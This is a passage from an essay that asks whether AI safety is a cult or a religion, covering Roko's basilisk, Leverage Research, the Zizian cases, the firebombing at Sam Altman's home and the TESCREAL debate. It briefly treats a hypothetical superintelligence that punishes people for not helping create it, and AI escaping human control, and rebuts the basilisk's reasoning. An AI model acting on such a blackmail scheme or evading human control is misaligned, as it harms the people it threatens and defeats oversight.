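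The fourth step looks absurd because a punishment cannot change the past. Roko relied on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if its choice also determined any accurate prediction of that choice. If people in 2010 could predict the AI accurately, its later choice would in this sense determine what they expected, and so how they behaved. But nobody can predict a superintelligence in that much detail, so it would gain nothing by punishing anyone. People can also make a policy of ignoring blackmail, which removes the reason for threatening them. And a different AI might punish everyone who had helped the first, so the argument cannot tell people which AI to help, just as Pascal's wager cannot tell them which of several rival gods to worship.

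Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the topic for years. In 2014 he wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct. He was alarmed that Roko had published an idea that Roko himself believed could get people tortured. Yudkowsky also thought that another version of the argument might work, and that nobody would benefit from looking for one.

The ban made the basilisk famous, because an idea that a forum of people who loved to argue refused to discuss sounded as if it might be true. RationalWiki, a site that mocks pseudoscience, kept a copy of the deleted post, and Reddit users started a forum about it. In 2014 Slate called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In LessWrong's 2016 user survey, only about a fifth of those who had read the argument had seen it in Roko's own post, and about as many had read it on RationalWiki.

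Few of them believed it. In the same survey, about 5% said the argument was correct and about 72% said it was wrong. The rest accepted the reasoning but thought it didn't apply. Users had had six years to read the rebuttals before the survey, so these figures may understate how many people took the argument seriously in 2010.

Beth Singler, the anthropologist who studied reactions to the basilisk, interprets it as implicit religion in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. She argues that the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments, and that people who expect the Singularity to be a being with a will of its own treat it somewhat as believers treat a god. She finds this striking in communities that openly look down on religion. The basilisk clearly draws on Pascal, but hardly anyone accepts the argument, so it can't play much of the role that religion plays in people's lives. Her interpretation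 better fits the broader expectation that a superintelligence will come and decide humanity's future, which many of the same people did hold.

Isbrücker (2024), in *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, objects that apocalyptic talk of this kind attributes agency to "what is functionally still just a tool". "Tool" is a poor description of today's AI agents, but even an AI that can act on its own has no reason to punish people for the past.

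Roko's basilisk is weak evidence that AI safety is a cult. A moderator overreacted and some readers were badly frightened, but users then criticized the moderator in public for years.

### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, a more serious case, was an independent research organization in the San Francisco Bay Area whose staff hoped to improve the world by first understanding the human mind. Ozy Brennan's 2025 essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes what happened there and similar trouble in other groups. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people, including some of their own former partners and the father of their child's best friend. Brennan got unusually frank answers because of these ties, though another writer might have asked harder questions about the community as a whole.

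Leverage's researchers began with Connection Theory, which was supposed to explain how all of a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They drew charts of one another's minds and practiced "belief reporting", in which a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Belief reporting could do harm by itself, because someone who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them and then leave.

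When the theory proved incomplete, researchers at Leverage turned to bodywork and other New Age practices. Some came to think that mental processes, which they called "demons", could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. The term was a metaphor at first, but many researchers gradually came to believe that the occult was a real way to influence the subconscious. People sometimes had to work around somebody's belief in demons even to decide whose turn it was to collect the groceries. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

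Staff lived together and mostly socialized and dated within the organization, which also provided their meals and transport and handled their mail. Research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups couldn't restrain the others. Brennan's interviewees didn't blame a single leader. A trainer who broke people down in a six-hour "debugging" session might be losing sleep to panic attacks caused by her own debugging. Groups with practical projects, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed much more normal.

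The accusations against Leverage come from former members and people who knew them, not from prosecutors. They concern psychology, and none of what went wrong involved AI research. Leverage supports the charge that AI safety is a cult only because it shared people and ambitions with the wider community.

### The Zizians

Outsiders call the associates of Ziz LaSota "Zizians". LaSota, a computer engineering graduate, moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the effective altruists and rationalists. She attended events run by the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on reasoning, until its staff became worried about her and stopped inviting her. In 2019 she and three others protested at one of its retreats, some in robes and masks, and police arrested them. When the first violent death occurred in 2022, the group had been enemies of the community's main institutions for about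 three years.

WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes the Zizians as very bright young computer scientists who seem to hold radical views on AI, gender, veganism and animal rights. None of the killings had come to trial by late 2026.

| Deaths | Whom prosecutors have charged | Where the case stands |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member, whom the landlord Curtis Lind shot when he was attacked in California, November 2022 | Two other members, over the attack and her death | Trial due in January 2027 |
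| Richard and Rita Zajko, Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko, in June 2026 | She denies killing them |
| Curtis Lind, California, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial |
| Border Patrol agent David Maland, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member whom another agent shot, Vermont, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, over Maland's death | She pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty |

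A judge in one of the California cases suspended proceedings because of doubts about the defendant's fitness to stand trial, according to Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025). In Pennsylvania, Michelle Zajko is charged with first-degree murder in her parents' deaths, according to ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026). The district attorney says that shell casings from the house match ammunition from Zajko's home and that she didn't act alone, but investigators haven't found the gun. Zajko has suggested that her father killed her mother and then himself. In Vermont, Youngblut's lawyer complained after eighteen months that he had received little of the government's evidence and that some of it might disappear from officers' phones, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order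 directing preservation of evidence* (2026).

Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the deaths. She has pleaded not guilty in Maryland to a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive. A judge approved a competency evaluation in that case, and she will now represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). She, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank also pleaded not guilty to state charges of trespassing and of possessing guns and drugs illegally. Scolforo and Whittle (2026) reported that one member of the group left jail on bail in February. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *Member of cultlike Zizians group charged in the killings of her parents*).

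Some journalists have gone further than the evidence. In a newsletter, Max Read called the Zizians a rationalist cult "implicated in at least six murders", but two of the six dead were members who died in clashes in which prosecutors say the group attacked first. The other four were a landlord, a couple in their late sixties and early seventies, and a border agent. Courthouse News called the Zizians an "anti-AI group", but none of these four worked on AI.

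Brennan blames an obscure version of decision theory, according to which a person should always escalate when threatened, because people will not threaten someone they know will fight back at any cost. This policy comes from the same family of ideas as the basilisk and fails in a similar way. It works only on opponents who know about it and can be deterred by it, and a landlord who sues for unpaid rent has probably never heard of it. Brennan is sure of this explanation, but also calls everything about the group's inner life speculative because its members had cut themselves off from their old friends. If the cases reach trial, there may be much better evidence of motive.

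### How much AI safety demands of its members

Scholars have proposed several lists of features for recognizing high-demand groups. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton listed eight in 1961, after interviewing people who had been through political "thought reform" in China. They include control of information, a demand for confession and a doctrine that nobody may question. The sociologist Janja Lalich, who once belonged to a strict Marxist party, later named four: charismatic authority, a transcendent belief system, systems of control and systems of influence. The table combines their main points with the demands on time, money and private life that define a high-demand group. Black Lotus, in the last column, was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Brennan describes its leader as an alleged rapist.

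| Feature | AI safety as a whole | Rationalist community | Offshoots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader nobody can challenge | No; its best-known figures disagree in public | Yudkowsky is very influential but mostly stays out of community organizing | Yes in Black Lotus, no at Leverage, disputed for the Zizians |
| A doctrine that explains everything | A shared worry, with widely differing estimates of the danger | The promise of an art of thinking better, which members constantly argue about | Connection Theory at Leverage, decision theory among the Zizians |
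| Control of work, money and housing | Ordinary jobs and grants | Some shared houses, with friends who are also colleagues | Leverage provided nearly everything; some Zizians lived together in trucks |
| Isolation from outsiders | Little, though many researchers avoid academic venues | Some, especially in the Bay Area | Severe |
| Confession and long group criticism | Rare | Occasional, in workshops and private circles | Sessions lasting many hours at Leverage and in Black Lotus |
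| A high price for leaving | Perhaps a change of career | Perhaps friends and a place to live | Some people who left Leverage could barely cope |

AI safety as a whole is not a high-demand group. A researcher can work on alignment at a university or a company, disagree with Yudkowsky about nearly everything, and keep normal working hours. The field depends heavily on a few large funders, which may discourage criticism of them, but many academic fields depend on one government agency for funding.

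The rationalist community is harder to judge because its members are involved to such different degrees. Someone who reads LessWrong in Ohio gives up some evenings, while someone in Berkeley may work, live and date within the community, and could lose a great deal by quarreling with it. Even so, it has well-known dissenters who keep their friends, and no authority assigns members jobs or spouses. It looks more like a close-knit subculture than a high-demand group, though for a few members the difference may be small.

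Leverage and Black Lotus meet most of the criteria. The Zizians probably do too, but nearly all the evidence about them comes from police, estranged friends and the defendants' court filings. Brennan writes that the Zizians have no former members, but one of the 2019 protesters has since told Rolling Stone about breaking off contact in 2022.

Critics can accept all of this and still say that a healthy community wouldn't have produced such groups. Read calls rationalism a "breeding ground", and Duncan argues that the public must understand the subculture before it can judge its warnings. To show that rationalism is unusually dangerous, someone would need to compare how often its small groups go wrong with how often other groups of ambitious young people in the same region do. Nobody has done this. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone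 else and that their dysfunction is just more interesting. Abusive workplaces rarely make national news unless they have some unusual feature, such as staff who believe in demons.

### What insiders say went wrong

In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", a blog post from December 2007, before LessWrong existed, Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift toward cultishness unless its members keep resisting. He compared this effort to air conditioning, which keeps a house cooler than the air outside only while it runs. On his account, even a group whose cause has no hidden flaw can become cultish, because people naturally favor their own group and admire a great idea more and more as they hear each other praise it.

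The warning was sensible, but it gave readers little idea of how to resist in practice. It may also have reassured some of them, since a group that has read an essay about cults can easily believe it has taken precautions.

Brennan places some of the blame on Yudkowsky's essays, known as the Sequences. These seem to promise that readers can learn to think better, solve their problems and join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. People who badly need such a promise find an ordinary community instead, and some keep looking. Many members of the dysfunctional groups were poor, mentally ill or estranged from their families, which also made it harder to leave.

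Most of Brennan's interviewees said that the groups' beliefs themselves did much of the damage, whereas many academics treat a cult's beliefs as excuses for coercion that works through isolation or lack of sleep. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, by acting on whatever follows from a belief, and who show "agency" by breaking ordinary rules to reach a goal. Someone with both habits and a mistaken theory can do far more harm than someone who merely holds the theory. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that members do hand their thinking over to others, "but not to the typical authorities".

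The apocalyptic stakes made this worse. If AI is about to kill everyone, being a nurse or a novelist can seem pointless, yet most people can't get a job in AI safety. Some people who can't will join any project that is supposed to help. Others spend years trying to repair their own minds so that they can be useful. This led to the endless conversations about psychology that Brennan considers the clearest warning sign. One interviewee described tense ten-hour discussions about what it meant that someone had eaten the last chip.

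Believing the stakes were high did not harm everyone. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early rationalist group house. He used to get out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on it. He learned to program there, recovered, and now has an ordinary job and donates to charity. Brennan thinks he fared better because the people around him helped him learn real skills. The Center for Applied Rationality also tested its techniques on outside volunteers, usually for about an hour, and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help.

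These comparisons make Brennan's explanation more convincing than a list of bad groups would, but Brennan chose the examples knowing how they had turned out. Brennan has suggested elsewhere that people who distrust authority and enjoy secret knowledge are drawn to rationalism. If so, some of them might have ended up in a damaging group whatever they had read about AI.

Brennan's advice includes keeping work, housing and therapy separate and having several friends who aren't rationalists. They also recommend "ethical injunctions", which are rules against doing certain things, such as murder, even when an argument for doing them seems very good.

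### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco before dawn, injuring nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, who was 20 and had no criminal record, outside OpenAI's offices, where he was allegedly threatening to kill everyone inside. Prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness.

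He was also very worried about human extinction. According to RNS, he had discussed violence against technology leaders on an anti-AI chat server. In a podcast interview that January, he called himself an "AI safetyist" and said Yudkowsky had influenced him. People in AI safety overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction", but he also partly blamed the attack on accelerationists, who want AI built quickly.

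On the day of the attack, the investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent accelerationist, wrote on X that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear "moral and legal responsibility" for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson. He is wrong about the legal responsibility, at least for people who only publish warnings. Under American law, speakers are generally not guilty of incitement unless they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Manson was guilty because he sent his followers to kill people, whereas nobody has produced evidence that anyone in AI safety told Moreno-Gama to attack Altman.

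A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone on earth has an obvious argument for stopping them by force, and people who spread that belief should expect some listeners to notice it. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. He was proposing that states enforce a treaty, not supporting private violence, but an unstable reader may miss the distinction. People who warn of extinction therefore have a duty to say plainly and often that violence is wrong and would set back their cause. This duty follows from the seriousness of their claim, so it would apply even if nobody had compared the field to a religion.

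A single attack is weak evidence of how dangerous a movement is. If such attacks happen at random, seeing exactly one in a given period is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average of anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks per period. Estimating the danger would also require knowing how many people believe the movement's warnings and how often similar people with other beliefs turn violent. Environmentalism and the campaign against abortion have both had violent followers, and few people judge climate science or the moral status of a fetus by those crimes.

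How a movement behaves after an attack is somewhat better evidence, because its members could have praised the attacker, raised money for him or kept quiet. In this case the movement's best-known figures condemned him at once. But condemnation takes little effort, and a more demanding test would be whether forums remove people who discuss violence before anyone acts on it.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

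People who call AI safety a cult often predict that if the world doesn't end, its members will make excuses and recruit harder than ever. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied followers of Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954. A flying saucer was supposed to rescue the believers first.

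Festinger and his colleagues predicted that believers would seek more converts after a failed prophecy if five conditions held. The believers had to be deeply convinced, and to have done something for the belief that was hard to undo, such as giving up a job. The prophecy had to be specific enough to fail, and believers had to recognize that it had failed. They also needed one another's support. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, Martin's group met these conditions and did seek converts. When no saucer came, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and members who had avoided reporters began telephoning them. The book attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Winning converts would ease it, because a belief feels more secure when more people share it.

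In 2025 Thomas Kelly published an article in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences* based on newly unsealed papers from the study. Kelly found that the group had been trying to win converts well before the flood date, and that afterwards most members soon gave up the belief and the group fell apart. Martin herself, however, went on reporting messages from space for decades. Kelly concluded that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it. The researchers had also interfered badly with the group. They invented psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted to having helped bring about the events of the final night.

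There were earlier reasons to doubt that failed prophecies usually make movements grow. In 1960 more than a hundred members of an American church went into underground shelters to await a nuclear war, and stayed for 42 days. The psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden found that they kept their faith when they came out but made no particular effort to convert anyone. Leaders do sometimes make excuses, as Elizabeth Clare Prophet did when she said that prayer had prevented a nuclear war in 1990, but that isn't evidence that their movements usually grow afterwards.

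Even if the book had been accurate, it would be a poor guide to AI safety, because most AI forecasts are not prophecies with a date. If one forecaster gives a 50% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 1%, someone undecided between them who finds everyone still alive ten years later should lower their confidence in the gloomier forecaster from 50% to about 34%. If the gloomier forecast had been 10%, which is close to what some researchers at AI companies now say, their confidence should fall only to about 48%. A person who hardly changed their mind in that case would be reasoning correctly, though from outside they might look like one of Martin's followers. A forecaster who had been nearly certain of a date could not justify changing their mind so little.

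The field already has one failed forecast to examine. Around 2001 the Singularity Institute guessed that the AI it planned to build would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It never built such a system. Yudkowsky had abandoned his early optimism well before the forecast date, and he later told readers to treat his writing from before about 2003 as obsolete. He still expected superintelligence, but he now thought it would probably cause human extinction.

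## The religion label in disputes over what counts as science

People who call AI safety a cult are objecting to how its members live, whereas a scientist who calls its claims religious is saying that they don't belong in science and don't need to be tested. This is the boundary work that Edinburgh's anatomists used against the phrenologist George Combe. Scientists and engineers have since used religious labels against people whose hopes or fears about computers and nanotechnology they considered excessive. Some of the people labeled this way set up their own institutions, some changed their vocabulary, and some fought back.

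Proving that the label did any damage is hard. A reviewer who thinks a paper reads like a sermon will usually find something else wrong with it, so is unlikely to mention religion in the rejection letter. Dates are more helpful, because if a claim had lost its standing before anyone called it religious, the label can't have been the cause.

### A joke from science fiction

In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. A reader in The WELL's online discussion *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012) traced the phrase to a scene in which the narrator mocks the Outwarders, whose descendants in the novel are machine minds. Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits MacLeod with the first use and calls it "clearly dismissive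 and ironic". Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes earlier mockery from a 1994 magazine, which described enthusiasm for the Singularity as an illness whose sufferers found microelectronics boring and genetic engineering obsolete. These writers and fans knew the idea well because Vernor Vinge was also a science fiction writer, and they did not control research funding.

The joke gained professional credibility in June 2008, when the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published its special report on the Singularity. The opening editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, used the words "creed" and "dogma" and repeated the nickname "rapture of the geeks". It complained that the science press kept running credulous articles about the Singularity, although the same editors would have been ashamed to publish stories about UFOs. This is a very plain example of boundary work, because the editorial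 tells journalists how to classify the subject.

The editorial also objected that believers knew too little neuroscience and always predicted the great breakthrough just in time to save themselves from dying. These objections have held up well for uploading, since nobody can copy a mind into a computer in 2026. But the editorial mostly treated immortality and machines that outthink people as a single idea, though the prospect of such machines has held up much better than that of immortality, and the religious vocabulary made it easier to dismiss both.

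Some believers in the Singularity rejected the religious label. Singularity Weblog's *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* (2011) argued that the Singularity is science, just as heart transplants are science and not miracles. A few months earlier, on the eve of the date a radio preacher had set for the Second Coming, First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011) had asked whether the Singularity was just a materialist version of the Rapture. The comparison was a criticism, since the Christian magazine also thought the preacher's theology was bad.

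Charles Stross, who wrote the comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* with Cory Doctorow, later called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy" in *dude you broke the future* (2018). He also claimed that the story of the Singularity amounts in many places to "and then a miracle happens". The heresy label adds nothing to this second criticism, which is useful because a critic can name the missing step and a believer can try to fill it in.

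The phrase also fits AI safety badly. In the Rapture, believers escape the disaster, but people who expect AI to kill everyone expect to die too.

### The skeptics of 2015

In 2015, not long after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", several leading AI researchers dismissed the danger. They included Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research lab in Seattle, and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. Ng said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. None of them relied much on religious comparisons at the time.

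Ng's argument was about timing. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) cites his view that the future is too uncertain for anyone to deal with such dangers usefully, and that clearer problems should come first. The computer scientist Michael Littman made the same case better in a 2015 interview, when he compared designing safeguards for superintelligence to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Stuart Russell replied to Ng's Mars joke that companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI, and that a closer analogy would be moving the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This reply works better against Ng than against Littman, because researchers in 2015 had few capable systems on which to test safeguards. Littman's objection has since lost most of its force, but only because researchers now have such systems to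 study.

LeCun argued from credentials, telling *IEEE Spectrum* in February 2015 that Ray Kurzweil had never written papers that taught anyone how to make progress in AI. Etzioni instead polled experts, asking 193 fellows of the main American AI society in 2016 when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said later than that, and 25% said never. He added the last two groups together and reported that 92.5% thought it was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni hadn't asked about risk, and that a person can reasonably worry about something more than 25 years away.

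All three have remained skeptical, but their arguments have changed:

- Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they wanted rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. He also gave GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, asked it to cut carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause them. He reported that he had failed to get it to kill anyone. The test was rather crude, and its result says little about more capable systems.
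- Etzioni proposed in 2020 that people should watch for "canaries", such as cars that drive as well as humans, before worrying about superintelligence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare waiting for canaries to collapse to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. Still, Etzioni had said what would change his mind, which few people on either side do. Driverless taxis now work in several American cities, so at least one canary looks unsteady. In 2023 he told The New York Times that "hypothetical" was a polite word for talk of existential risk, and the next year he started a nonprofit to detect political deepfakes.
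- LeCun argued in 2019, with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, that evolution gave people a drive to dominate and that machines need not have one. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that AI doomism was becoming indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion. He has since left the company, now called Meta, to develop a different kind of AI. His designs include built-in objectives and guardrails, so he differs from alignment researchers largely over how hard these will be to get right.

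LeCun publicly used the religious label when the warnings were gaining ground. Hardly anyone needed it in 2015. Timnit Gebru recalls in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that many people in the field laughed when Musk talked about AI and the devil, and that she could avoid anyone who took him seriously. At least in these cases, the label looks more like a response to the warnings' growing influence than the reason they lacked influence before.

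People who warn about AI do boundary work too. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort objections by the "type of mistaken thinking involved", compare them with other kinds of skepticism about science, and separate reasonable skeptics from "denialists". Sorting objections this way assumes that they are wrong. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) found that both sides felt dismissed. Alignment researchers complained of hearing the label "pseudo-religious" instead of an argument, while researchers who study present harms complained that others dismissed their concerns as "pet issues". Bristow and colleagues think one of the root disagreements is over how likely AI is to escape human control, which neither label helps anyone estimate.

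### Seven ideologies under one name

Gebru and Émile Torres have made the most ambitious attempt to describe AI safety as part of a religion. While writing a paper about the race to build AGI, published in First Monday in 2024, they kept having to list the same movements after each person's name, so they coined the acronym TESCREAL. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with effective altruists.

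| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically |
| Extropianism | The first organized transhumanist movement, which grew up around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | The Singularity is coming, and people should help bring it about |
| Cosmism, in its modern form | Humans should merge with machines, spread through space and eventually re-engineer the universe |
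| Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better, as Yudkowsky's community tries to do |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and argument to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority |

The claimed descent from eugenics begins with Francis Galton and his followers, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist, popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Gebru and Torres place modern transhumanism in a second wave of eugenics, which followed once genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, find four things the seven ideologies share: a common history and membership, a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great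 influence in the technology industry.

The link between Huxley and transhumanism is real, but it is weaker for the later movements in the acronym. Effective altruists who buy malaria nets are connected to Huxley mainly through people they know. Rejecting an idea because of its origins would also repeat the genetic fallacy. Galton and his successors developed much of modern statistics, and *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, recommends an article on that history.

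Evidence of recent prejudice is more damaging than intellectual ancestry. Torres (2023), in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, describes coming across an openly racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 and called disgusting when he apologized for it. Torres also objects that leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence. A reader could reasonably trust such people less about whose welfare matters, but whether engineers can control a superintelligence is a separate question.

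Gebru and Torres also claim that doomers, who expect catastrophe from advanced AI, and accelerationists share one faith. They say both groups want people to become digital, live forever and colonize space, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone before that happens. Torres, who describes effective altruists and accelerationists as disagreeing about timing, told RNS that "family disputes can be vicious". Some accelerationists have enjoyed the label, and Marc Andreessen for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile.

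One of Gebru and Torres's arguments does not depend on their claims about eugenics or religion. They say that engineers can't test a system properly without knowing what it is for, and that a machine meant to do everything has no defined purpose to test against. They therefore want researchers to build systems with a clear and limited scope. Many people in AI safety would agree that general systems are hard to test, and some want companies to stop building them for that reason.

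Other writers have used the label more loosely. In May 2023 Gebru wrote that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on neural networks, had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. Her evidence, according to People of Color in Tech (2023), was that he had written about rogue AI and cited people like Bostrom. That standard would cover almost anyone who takes the danger seriously and reads about it.

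*The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It* (Wallens, October 2026) uses TESCREAL to cast doubt on warnings from current and former employees of AI companies. Wallens asks why the companies don't shut their systems down if extinction is imminent. That is a fair question for a chief executive, but it doesn't discredit Jacob Coxon, who resigned. Wallens also wrongly defines extropianism as the belief that cloning is the best way to improve humanity.

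### Objections, and Torres's reply

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told RNS that TESCREAL "is highly polemical" and ignores many strands in the history of AI that don't fit. He didn't list them there, but the field's early history offers examples. The researchers who named the field in the 1950s already hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence, more than thirty years before the first extropians, and the American military paid for much of the early work. Gebru partly answers this by saying that other scholars have found eugenic ideas among those early researchers too. But this moves the argument away from the seven ideologies, and it doesn't explain why companies with no interest in immortality also want machines that can replace expensive workers.

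Ozy Brennan objects that the acronym groups together people who disagree about essentials. Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, Brennan told RNS, while many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone or build a paradise for immortals. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the two camps share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon get very strange. A medieval peasant would similarly notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan thinks Torres mistakes premises that shape a conversation for a creed that everyone in it accepts. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to be uploaded, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said he has never met a cosmist.

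Torres replied to Lazar that the concept is relatively new and increasingly used. On whether it is polemical, Torres said "that's in the eye of the beholder", and argued that the movement is dangerous, powerful and often racist, which is good reason to be upset. But growing use doesn't show that a category is accurate, and anger about racism doesn't fill the gaps in a history of AI. The comparison with family disputes is a better defense against Brennan, who concedes that Lutherans argue most bitterly with other Lutherans.

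The family resemblance also creates a difficulty for Torres, who expects the pursuit of TESCREAL's goals to end in human extinction and supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. If predicting extinction from AI and demanding that people prevent it makes someone a member of the faith, Torres is a member. Also requiring members to hope for a digital paradise would exclude Torres, along with everyone in AI safety who only wants people to survive.

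In Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, Isaac Barnes May, a legal scholar at Yale, applies a legal test for religion to effective altruism and rationalism. May uses three questions that an American judge proposed in a 1979 case about Transcendental Meditation: whether a belief system deals with ultimate concerns, whether it is comprehensive, and whether it has outward signs such as ceremonies or clergy. May argues that both movements pass, citing their interest in the idea that the universe is a simulation, their shared books, and their pledges to give away a tenth of their income. May concludes that policymakers need not treat such views as "dispassionate expertise".

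May admits that the third question is the hardest to satisfy. The answers to the first two rely heavily on the simulation idea, which a person can reject and still worry about AI. May also mentions a Supreme Court opinion that called Henry David Thoreau's rejection of society philosophical and personal, and therefore not religious. That description seems to fit an engineer worried about AI at least as well. More basically, American courts ask what counts as religion to decide what the government may support or must tolerate, not whether someone's claims about AI are correct.

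May's practical advice is milder than the argument for it. May thinks people in these movements should be heard, but that the public should know about their affiliations. May cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom a New York Times podcast introduced as an AI researcher without mentioning effective altruism. Mentioning it would have been useful to listeners, but the introduction was accurate, since Kokotajlo had also worked at OpenAI.

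### How nanotechnology lost Drexler

In the late 1990s, people who expected technology to bring utopia or doom mostly had nanotechnology in mind, according to Globeistan's *Techno-pipe dreams*. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines called assemblers that would build almost anything by positioning molecules precisely. He thought they would bring cheap solar power and cures for cancer, but might also copy themselves without limit and consume the living world, which he called the "gray goo" problem. Like many people in AI safety today, Drexler described both a paradise and a catastrophe, and he founded the Foresight Institute to help reach the first and avoid the second.

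Other scientists wanted to use the word "nanotechnology" for something else. Garfinkel (1990), in *Nanotechnology Critique*, quotes the director of a Cornell laboratory who used it to mean making ever smaller devices with chip-making methods. The dispute mattered more once governments began to spend large research budgets on the subject. In 1996 *Scientific American* ran a skeptical article that associated Drexler's followers with cargo cults, whose members on Pacific islands were said to build imitation runways in the hope that planes would bring them goods. Foresight published a long rebuttal.

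The warnings became famous in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Joy traced his alarm to meeting Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Researchers who had just persuaded the government to pay for nanotechnology now had to explain that it wouldn't consume the planet.

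Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, led the attack on assemblers. He argued that a machine placing a single atom would have to control all the atoms around it, and that its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that his machines needed no such fingers, because they would guide molecules into contact much as enzymes do. Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," in their last exchange, which a chemists' magazine published on December 1, 2003.

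Two days later, President Bush signed a law authorizing about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Drexler had popularized the word "nanotechnology", but the money went to other people. An earlier draft of the law had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, his subject. The final version called for a study of molecular self-assembly, which chemists were already working on.

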